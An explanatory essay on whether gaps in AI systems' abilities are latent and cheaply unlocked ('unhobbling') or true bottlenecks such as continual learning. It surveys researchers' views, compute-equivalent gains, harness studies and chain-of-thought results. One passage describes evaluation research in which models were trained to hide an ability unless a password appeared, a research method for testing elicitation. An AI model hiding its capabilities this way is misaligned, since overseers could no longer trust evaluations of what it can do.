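# Unhobbling or bottleneck: two views of what AI systems still cannot do

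## What the two views claim

Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that writes working software and passes specialist examinations may still fail at a task that a junior office worker finds easy. Researchers mostly agree that such gaps exist but disagree about what causes them. On one view, a trained model already has many of the abilities it seems to lack, and changes to its later training or use that take little effort will bring them out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such changes "unhobbling" in 2024. On the other view, a few abilities are missing altogether and current methods may not produce them. Their absence is a bottleneck because it limits the value of everything else the model can do.

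A model can write good code and still be no better at its job after six months than it was on the first day. A human employee would by then have learned what the customers like and how the boss wants things done. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, called the lack of this kind of learning a huge bottleneck. He reported spending over a hundred hours on small language-model tools to help produce the show, and he rated the models five out of ten at the work. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves, and he found no way to make a model do the same.

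Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, thinks the same gap is much less of an obstacle. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Patel asked him when a model would match a video editor with six months in the job. Amodei answered partly with an example from programming. He said a new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code and has what it needs within one session. Patel objected that code is a special case, because a codebase is itself a written record of the work and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Neither man claimed that the model itself changes over the six months, but they disagreed about whether it has to.

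### How a language model learns, and what it keeps

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Amodei told Patel that this takes trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters in a lifetime. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not yet been trained to answer questions.

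Later training adjusts the same weights for narrower purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described the simple version of reinforcement learning to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take thousands of steps before it produces a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and the training program uses that one score to reinforce or discourage every step.

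Once a developer releases a model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed. Users can then give it new information only through the context window, the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time. Learning from that material is called in-context learning. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the 2024 essay in Situational Awareness in which Aschenbrenner set out the unhobbling argument, describes how Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. It did so at about human level, using a dictionary and grammar materials in its context window. Such learning lasts only as long as the material stays there. Continual learning, the ability that Patel finds missing, would mean gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after release, without losing what the model knew before.

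A harness, which developers also call a scaffold, is the ordinary software around a model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and repeated calls. A harness might prompt a model for a plan, then for several possible solutions, then for a criticism of each. It can also save notes to a file and put them back into the context window later. This gives the model something like a memory without changing its weights, and much of the dispute is over how much such substitutes can achieve.

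### Aschenbrenner's argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner forecast how capable models would be by the end of 2027 by counting three sources of progress. The first two, more computing power and more efficient algorithms, produce better base models, and he estimated that each was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. The third is unhobbling, which includes both giving a model tools and releasing its latent capabilities, which are things a trained model can already do but does not show in ordinary use. Tools are different because they add something the model lacked, as a calculator does. He grouped the two because both are cheap compared with pretraining and work on an existing base model.

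Aschenbrenner's first premise is that a model learns more in pretraining than it shows. To predict the next word of an arbitrary text well, a model has to form rich internal representations of what the text is about, but by default it uses them only to continue text. He compared this to making a person answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, and their failure would be little evidence of what they could do with pencil and paper. Until about 2022, he noted, people generally used language models for mathematics this way.

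The second premise is historical: past fixes of this sort brought large gains at low cost. These are his main examples.

| Fix | What it changes | Gain reported in Situational Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | The model answers the question instead of merely continuing the text | Raters liked a small model with it about as much as a model over 100 times larger without it |
| Step-by-step prompting | The model writes out its working first | Comparable to more than 10 times the effective training compute on mathematics and reasoning |
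| Scaffolding | Software divides the job into planning, attempts and criticism | GPT-4 rose from about 2% to 14–23% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems |
| Longer context | The model can take in more material at once | From about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro; no single performance figure |
| Further training of GPT-4 after release | The developer improves the later stages of training | From about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems |

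Situational Awareness adds two broader measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, surveyed techniques of this kind and found that they typically raised benchmark scores as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, tested versions of GPT-4 on its own set of multi-step tasks. The base model completed 5% of them, the model with the later training it had at release completed 20%, and the model with better later training, tools and scaffolding completed nearly 40%. The METR result is the most informative of these figures because pretraining stayed the same. But the later training changed the weights, so the rise may reflect both abilities the base model already had and abilities the later training added.

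The third premise extends the pattern to the faults that remained in mid-2024. Aschenbrenner named five:

- Models had no long-term memory.
- They could not use a computer, apart from a few limited tools.
- They mostly did not think before answering.
- They could take part only in short exchanges, and could not go away for a day or a week and come back with a finished piece of work.
- They knew little about the user's own setting, such as the company and its projects.

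He proposed three remedies. He treated the lack of memory and local knowledge as an "onboarding problem", comparing GPT-4 to a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier and had read nothing. A very long context window, he suggested, might hold the company documents and message history that such an employee absorbs in the first month.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposed letting models use far more computation while answering, to address the lack of thought and the short exchanges. GPT-4 could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that equals a few minutes of work, and several million tokens would equal months. To estimate the benefit roughly, he used a result from the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training.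 If language models followed a similar ratio, 10,000 times more computation while answering would match about 1,000 times more pretraining, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner himself made the estimate conditional on that ratio, which may be too optimistic for language models because Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner.

His last remedy, which he thought the most straightforward of the three, was to let models operate a computer through the screen, as a person does. Together the remedies would turn the chatbot into what he called a drop-in remote worker, an agent that joins a firm, learns how it works and completes projects lasting weeks. He expected this by 2027 and thought it might not require base models much better than GPT-4.

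### Where the argument gives ground

Aschenbrenner's own footnotes weaken the third premise. In the main text of Situational Awareness, he writes that a model in a sense already has "most of the raw capabilities" for long projects and needs only a few extra skills to put them together. A footnote explains that models lacked those skills because the internet contains hardly any records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work. Pretraining therefore gave models little to learn them from, and acquiring them "will require a new kind of training". A skill that a model must learn this way is not latent in the strict sense. The best reading of his claim is that the components were present and a small amount of reinforcement learning would teach the model to combine them, which is a reasonable bet. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which came out later in 2024, gained their skill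 through training of roughly this sort. The bet therefore did well on the third of the five faults he lists, but that does not mean the skill was latent before the training.

Memory is the harder case. Another footnote in Situational Awareness describes a "missing middle" between pretraining and in-context learning. A person who studies a textbook turns short-term understanding into lasting skill through practice, but Aschenbrenner acknowledged that models had no equivalent way to move what they learn in context back into the weights. He expected training on synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning to fill this gap. A year later, Patel identified the same gap as what keeps models from doing ordinary jobs. The two writers agree that the gap exists, and the onboarding remedy works around it by making the context window longer.

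Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that his forecast could fail. He wrote that unhobbling might not go as far as he hoped, leaving the world with "merely expert chatbots" instead of expert coworkers, and he thought the supply of such fixes was probably finite. He did not discuss a further weakness, which is that his list of past fixes includes only those that worked. It omits attempts that brought little and faults that resisted every attempt, so it shows that easy fixes can yield large gains but not how often a fault will turn out to have an easy fix.

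### The bottleneck view at its strongest

A weak version of the bottleneck view treats some current failure as permanent. Aschenbrenner rebuts it easily in Situational Awareness, which recounts several such predictions that the next generation of models overturned. The strong version starts from the nature of jobs. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observes that a working day contains perhaps a hundred small acts of judgement, which depend on the firm, the colleagues and what happened last week. These differ between workers and from day to day, so no developer can train a model on all of them beforehand. Workers are valuable because they learn to make these judgements from a remark or a mistake, and a system that cannot do so will automate many tasks but few whole jobs.

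Patel also points out that AI companies pay for specially built practice environments in which models learn to operate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasons that this spending would be pointless if a system that learns on the job like a person were close, because the system would learn Excel when it needed it. A defender of the companies can reply that it is cheaper to teach a common tool once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but not for knowledge specific to one company, which he thinks makes up more of most jobs than people in the AI industry suppose.

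Patel also concedes that researchers have already solved several problems that people once took for the last bottleneck, including general understanding and reasoning, yet models still cannot do most office jobs from end to end. He concludes that work involves more than he had realised, and expects that in 2030, after much progress on continual learning, he will name yet another missing ability. He may well be right, but his view becomes difficult to test if he replaces each solved bottleneck with a new one. His examples also show researchers overcoming supposed barriers with the methods of the day.

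### Who holds which version

The people whom commentators place on this side disagree about what is missing. Patel thinks it is the ability to learn from experience, though he expects systems to match people at this within a decade or two. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before he left the company, emphasizes how models handle failure. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says he sees no very good mechanism for a model to update its internal knowledge when an attempt goes wrong, and that he would not call a system generally intelligent until it could get itself unstuck.

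Sutskever thinks the problem is generalisation, which is how well a model applies what it has learned to situations unlike its training. He told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and does worse in later life than a classmate who practised for 100. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. This was widely reported as a claim that scaling was over. He corrected that reading, writing that current methods will continue to bring improvements but that something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

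Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, appears to hold the most radical version. Patel paraphrased his argument to Amodei, cautioning that Sutton might not put it that way. In this paraphrase, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and tailor-made environments to learn PowerPoint, and models' need for them suggests that the industry is scaling the wrong thing. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, holds a related position. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score on a practised skill is weak evidence of intelligence.

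Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has doubted that language models can learn how the physical world works. Situational Awareness cites his 2022 prediction that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions, and claims that GPT-4 did so with ease a year later. Aschenbrenner opposes LeCun's view, and correct answers to questions about objects on tables are weaker evidence against it than he implies. They do refute the claim that language models cannot reason about physical interactions at all.

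One version of the bottleneck view does not assume that an algorithm is missing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, questioned the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about it. Narayanan said that models can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, where data arrive slowly and mistakes are expensive, which limits the speed of progress. He had also seen no evidence that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. Unusually for this debate, he said what evidence would change his mind: skills learned in games carrying over substantially to open-ended tasks, convincing simulations, or a small team making an agent reliable at something like shopping, even if the agent was too slow and costly to sell.

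Some people stand between the two camps and think the problems are real but solvable. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that they are tractable but difficult. Amodei grants that models need far more data than people do and calls this a puzzle. But he told Patel that broad training and in-context learning might together be enough, and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

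### Three kinds of gap

Separating three reasons why a model may fail at a task clarifies much of the disagreement. The ability may be latent, so that a better prompt, more relevant context or a better harness can bring it out without changing the weights. It may be learnable, meaning that the trained model lacks it but current methods can supply it with more or different data. Or there may be a fundamental barrier, which current methods cannot overcome at any feasible scale, though a new method might.

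Patel's trouble with his editing tools has attracted all three diagnoses. He had noticed that a model gave useful suggestions after he rewrote a few paragraphs in front of it, but forgot his style when the session ended. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought much of this was a "Skill Issue" on the user's part. He suggested collecting good examples of the style and putting them into the context at the start of every session, which treats the ability as latent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply appears in an archived copy of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thought the gap was learnable. He expected that simple further training mixed with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for these particular tasks, but nobody had yet packaged that training as an easy product. On the view that Patel attributes to Sutton, neither fix addresses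 the real problem, because the user or the developer does the learning that the model ought to do.

A single example can show both a learnable gap and one that may be fundamental. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. He was surely right about that task, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. A model can be trained for each task, but current methods may be unable to produce one that learns such tasks on its own from a colleague's explanation. Greenblatt, in his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, doubts that current methods have this limit. He holds that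 models trail people in two measurable respects, judging their own work reliably and learning much from each example, and that both were improving. If he is right, the gap is one of degree, and the open question is what it would take to close it.

"Bottleneck" describes how much a gap matters, whatever its cause, so a latent ability can be a bottleneck. Base models already held a great deal of knowledge that ordinary people could not get at, and according to Situational Awareness, cheap training on human feedback made ChatGPT useful to the public. The macrophage example shows that learnable gaps can also add up to a bottleneck. And a gap that current methods cannot close may matter less than it seems. In June 2026 Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models remain vastly less efficient learners than people, but granted that companies can profit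 from wasteful training because they spread its cost over billions of sessions.

How much a gap matters also depends on the job. In his June 2025 reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt accepted that learning might be what held models back in Patel's podcast work, but he thought something else limited them first on most useful tasks. Models of that time fell short of a software engineer with three hours to spend, and he thought this was because they were bad agents or simply confused.

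## How a latent capability can be told from a missing one

A model's failure at a task does not by itself show why it failed. Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that a latent ability may look exactly like an absent one if researchers compare only what models do unprompted. Choosing between the rival diagnoses of Patel's editing tools would require other evidence, such as how much effort a fix takes and what else it improves. Five tests cover most of that evidence.

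| Test | Question | Unhobbling view expects | Bottleneck view expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Is the fix cheap next to pretraining? | A better prompt, a harness or a little training is enough | The fix needs a great deal of new data, or nobody finds one |
| Presence | Does the unmodified model ever do the thing? | Yes, now and then | No, however often it tries |
| Transfer | Does the fix help on tasks it was not made for? | Yes, wherever the same ability matters | No, the gain stops at the practised tasks |
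| Trend | Does the gap shrink across model generations without data made for it? | Yes | Only where developers pay for such data |
| Limit | Does a proof or scaling law say that current methods cannot close the gap? | No, or only under conditions that developers can change | Yes, at any feasible scale |

A learnable ability gives mixed results, because it fails the presence test but may pass the cost test.

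### Cost and the compute-equivalent gain

The compute a fix requires is small or large only relative to the extra pretraining compute that would bring the same improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure for this comparison called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score as much as the fix does. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the fix, and a model without the fix would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ divided by C.

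Suppose that a test score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and that a fix adds 7 points. The fix is worth seven tenths of a tenfold step, so the gain is 10^0.7, or about 5. One of the paper's estimates uses the same method for a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. About 200 times more pretraining raised the score from 52% to 72%. Having people mark every step of the verifier's training examples, instead of having a program check only the final answers, added 8 points. The gain is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8.

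For most fixes, the published results allowed only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 at questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute, so the gain from using tools had to be more than 20-fold.

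Their study is a survey of fourteen techniques, which they sorted into five types. They took the results from other papers and ran no experiments themselves. The table gives one example of each type.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
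| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible programs and tests them | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | 1 |

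Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The one-time compute needed to add a technique was typically below 1% of the original training compute and sometimes below 0.01%. The compute needed to run the model varied more. Many techniques added none, but others multiplied the compute per answer by a hundred or more. The figures leave out human labour, which can be large. The step-by-step marking in the verifier example needed 800,000 labels, or thousands of hours of work. The survey is evidently the Epoch one behind Aschenbrenner's range of 5 to 30.

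These results support the unhobbling view in that the fixes took few resources, but such a fix does not necessarily release a latent capability. For example, the model probably learned some new mathematics from the cleaned scientific papers, as well as getting better at using what it had already learned.

### Where the measure fails

The compute-equivalent gain depends on both how much the fix helps and how steeply the score rises with compute. If the score in the worked example rose by only 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, the same 7-point fix would have a gain of 10^7, or ten million, even though it improved the model by the same amount. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, Google's mathematics model. A simple fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million on the MATH test for the model's further training combined with a vote among many answers. They thought some of these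 estimates were implausibly high.

If the curve levels off below the new score, C′ does not exist and the gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues give the example of agents that browse the web or run code, which a language model alone cannot do at any size. They therefore gave no estimate for several scaffolding techniques and suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead.

The two views differ most over these cases. Suppose larger models never got better at learning a user's preferences, and someone then wrote a memory harness that solved the problem. Aschenbrenner could call this the best unhobbling yet, since a change that took little compute had done what no amount of pretraining could. A defender of the bottleneck view could answer that the harness supplied a part the model lacked. The measure cannot settle this disagreement. It also cannot be applied to a fault that nobody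 has fixed, because there is no new score to match. It works best for abilities that improve with scale anyway, which the two sides argue about least.

The gain can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute and warns that a single multiplier can mislead. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates improvements that help equally at any scale from those that do little, or even hurt performance, until compute is large. Both papers discuss training methods, but scale also matters for fixes that need little compute, since step-by-step prompting helped large models more than small ones. Davidson and colleagues measured each fix at a single scale. They also acknowledged that they had overestimated the gain from step-by-step prompting, because the large model they compared was trained on too little data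 for its size. When they used newer models, the gains were smaller.

### Whether the 2023 picture still holds

Estimates of the benefit from later training have stayed consistent. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1 with GPT-4o and found a gain equivalent to roughly ten times as much pretraining for early reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that enhancements after pretraining improve efficiency a further threefold each year. This is a developer's rough guess, but it fits the other figures.

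The claim that training after pretraining takes little compute has held up less well. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up the later training of a smaller model. For a flagship model built this way, later training is a major investment rather than a small addition to pretraining.

Results on how much the harness matters seem to conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model did far better in one harness than in another. On a small set of software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with SWE-Agent, a harness for programming, and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% with SWE-Agent and 12% with the general-purpose harness. Yet METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the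 specialised harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI did no better than METR's own harnesses, one of which simply has the model act, look at the result and repeat. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

These findings are compatible if a poor harness can severely reduce a model's performance while good harnesses give similar results. A poor harness could then make an ability look absent, as the unhobbling view predicts, but replacing a good harness with a more elaborate one may add little, at least in programming.

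Many of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the two sides use different amounts of computation. If one harness lets a model make 80 attempts and another allows only one, a higher score may reflect only the extra computation. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time. A fair comparison gives both sides the same amount of computation or shows how each score changes as computation increases.

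Using more tokens does not always raise the score. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving other models through further training. Extra tokens produced clear gains on easy tests, but on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million more tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents used the extra computation to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. High token use may also be a sign that a run is failing. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one.

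### Presence

The simplest way to look for a latent ability is to let the unmodified model try many times. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A rare success is some evidence that the model has the ability, but on a multiple-choice test it will sometimes guess correctly.

Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may know an answer and still be marked wrong for giving it in the wrong format. Donoway and colleagues describe how this distorts measurements of training. The model learns the required format within a few examples, so its score jumps early, while any real gain in ability comes more slowly. They recommend scoring only the answer itself.

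A long run of failures does not prove that an ability is missing, either. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that researchers have sometimes drawn new abilities out of a model long after its release. To test the methods for doing this, they trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They knew the ability was there, so they could check whether a method found it. Nobody knows this about an ordinary model, so a failed search is weak evidence that the ability is missing unless the researchers tried hard to find it.

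A more exact approach is to measure how much a model has to learn before it can do the task. Donoway and colleagues propose a quantity called excess description length. During further training, they record how badly the model predicts each new example before it learns from that example. They then subtract the error that the finished model still makes on unseen examples, and add up the differences:

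EDL = Σ (error on example *i* before learning from it − final error on unseen examples)

The total, in bits, is the amount of useful information the model learned from the data. If the training answers are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new cases, so the expected total is zero. If the model already has the skill, a few examples may be enough to show it which skill to use. A model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example can show which kind of answer the user wants.

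*Bits That Count* reports that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully trained one, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few weights can hardly store a new skill. This is the best direct evidence for Aschenbrenner's premise that models learn more in pretraining than they show. But the tasks in *Bits That Count* were familiar ones, such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and nobody has shown that a few bits would draw out an ability to improve over six months in a job.

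### Transfer, and human knowledge in the harness

A fix that releases a general ability should help with tasks its designers never considered. Step-by-step prompting did fairly well by this standard. In the results Davidson and colleagues reviewed, it improved arithmetic, common-sense questions and symbolic puzzles, though by very different amounts. Toolformer barely improved at translation, despite having a translation tool. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had a gain above 3,900 when raters judged how well it followed instructions, which its training rewarded, but it had no gain on many other language tests. A large gain may therefore apply only to the task the fix was designed for.

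A harness may also contain its writer's knowledge of the task. If an expert specifies which steps to take, in what order and with which tools, the model's score partly reflects the expert's skill. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests agents on data about where biological activity occurs in tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a specialised harness called Latch. Most of the improvement came on tasks with many steps, and it held across several laboratory platforms. Latch may have helped Opus to organise long pieces of work, which would be unhobbling, or it may have supplied knowledge of how biologists handle such data. Testing the same harness in an unrelated field would help to distinguish these explanations.

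The contributions of model and harness may not simply add up. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined agents on CORE-Bench, a test of whether they can reproduce published research. Agents repaired problems directly 82% of the time in one harness and 49% in another, where they lost marks when their fallback methods failed. The harness limited which solutions were available, and the model determined how well it used them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between model rankings from different harnesses, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on the hard version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on a test of web browsing, although the second figure is very uncertain. The paper recommends testing each model in several harnesses before drawing conclusions about the model.

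### Trend, and test material in the training data

If a gap closes as models improve generally, without work aimed at closing it, it was probably not a fundamental barrier. Harnesses give some evidence of this, since newer models seem to need less help from them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was narrower, from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though it combines two versions of the model. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that elaborate harnesses mostly help stronger models less, though the benefit did not always decline smoothly. Very weak models may be unable to use a complicated harness, while very strong ones can manage with a simple one.

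Developers seldom publish their training data, so it is hard to establish that nobody made data for the task. A shrinking gap may only mean that developers bought practice environments for this one task, as Patel would expect.

The test may also have got into the training data. A model that has seen the questions and answers can repeat the answers without having the ability, which makes a trend look steeper and can produce a false success on the presence test. In the discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a reader objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to popular tests and that test material leaks into training data over time, though the reader suspected that leakage was a small factor. The author agreed that these were important limitations. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its tasks come from public code. Fresh or private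 questions are the best protection against this problem.

### Limits from scaling laws and proofs

In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in the MATH test, and scores rose slowly with model size. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" concluded from this slow rise that simply making models larger would be impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms. *Situational Awareness* presents this as another failed prediction, since the best score reached 50% within about a year and later passed 90%.

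But the prediction may well have been right that larger models alone would be impractical. Minerva, which reached the 50%, had further training on scientific papers and chose its answers by majority vote. Davidson and colleagues note that a Minerva with 8 billion weights beat a model with 540 billion that lacked the extra training, so the advance that the field needed took relatively little compute. A scaling law, such as the Chinchilla formula that relates a model's error to its size and data, describes the method that produced the data points and doesn't limit what a different method could achieve.

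A mathematical proof is stronger evidence than a fitted curve, but it also depends on its assumptions. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) considers a network of points joined by one-way links. A harness repeatedly asks the model only whether one point links directly to another, keeps a list of the points it has visited, and so works out whether any route leads from the start to the goal. The paper proves that a model with a fixed number of layers and a feasible size cannot work this out by itself for every network, even if it writes out a short chain of reasoning. The proof relies on a conjecture in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. If the conjecture is true, a model can have every component of an ability without having the ability itself.

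Gai and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on competition mathematics in a harness that combined 85 calls to the model, and it solved 43.6% of the problems. When they trained the same model on records of those runs and had it answer in a single attempt, its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion weights closed the gap after the same training. In a separate experiment with arithmetic, a longer chain of reasoning also closed the gap. The limit therefore depends on the model's size and how long it reasons, both of which developers can change.

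## Step-by-step reasoning and the limits of a single pass

Before 2022, researchers usually tested a language model on mathematics by showing it a few questions with their final answers and then asking a new one, which it had to answer immediately. On problems with several steps, larger models did only slightly better than small ones, so it seemed that scale alone would not teach models to reason. Two experiments in 2022 got far better results from the same models by having them write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Aschenbrenner introduces unhobbling with this example in Situational Awareness and calls the change "a small algorithmic tweak".

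### Worked examples and one added sentence

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight word problems with written-out solutions before each test question. In one of them, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11. The new prompt first explained that two cans of three make six balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The models' weights did not change. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems (the GPT-3 sizes are estimates).

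| Model | Weights | Correct when answering at once | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous best result of 55%, set by a GPT-3 trained specially for such problems and helped by a verifier. The small models did not improve and often did slightly worse. They wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and some never reached an answer.

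The benefit also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the working. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, the working raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Wei and colleagues tested several other explanations for why the working helped, using the largest LaMDA model. To test whether the model only needed to produce more tokens, and so do more computation, before answering, they had it write a row of dots instead of the working. It scored 6.4%, about the same as with no working. To test whether the worked examples only reminded it of relevant knowledge, they had it write its reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. The working therefore helped only when it had content and came before the answer.

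Worked examples might still have taught the models a method. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. A second prompt asked for the final answer. With a version of GPT-3, this raised the score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. One sentence cannot teach arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the skill already. The wording also mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, barely better than adding nothing. As in the first experiment, small models did not benefit.

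Some of the reported gains are smaller than they look. One task asked whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each either flipped it or left it alone. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%, but with a different prompt for the final answer the starting score was 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from answer format, the distortion that Donoway and colleagues warn about. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

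Even so, this is one of the field's clearest examples of a latent capability. The fix was one sentence, the unmodified model already solved some of the problems, and the same sentence helped with arithmetic, dates and letter puzzles. Wei and colleagues also describe how easily researchers can miss such an ability. Two of them tried and failed to write worked examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. A third then wrote a prompt that got the model to do it perfectly.

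### Why one pass can do only so much

The models in these experiments are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer sends every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer gathers information from the tokens so far and then processes the result. One trip through the stack is called a pass, and each pass produces one new token.

The model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, and each layer uses only what the layer below has produced. A longer prompt therefore requires more computation, but it does not allow more steps that each depend on the one before. A model with 100 layers has 100 layers' worth of such steps whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand.

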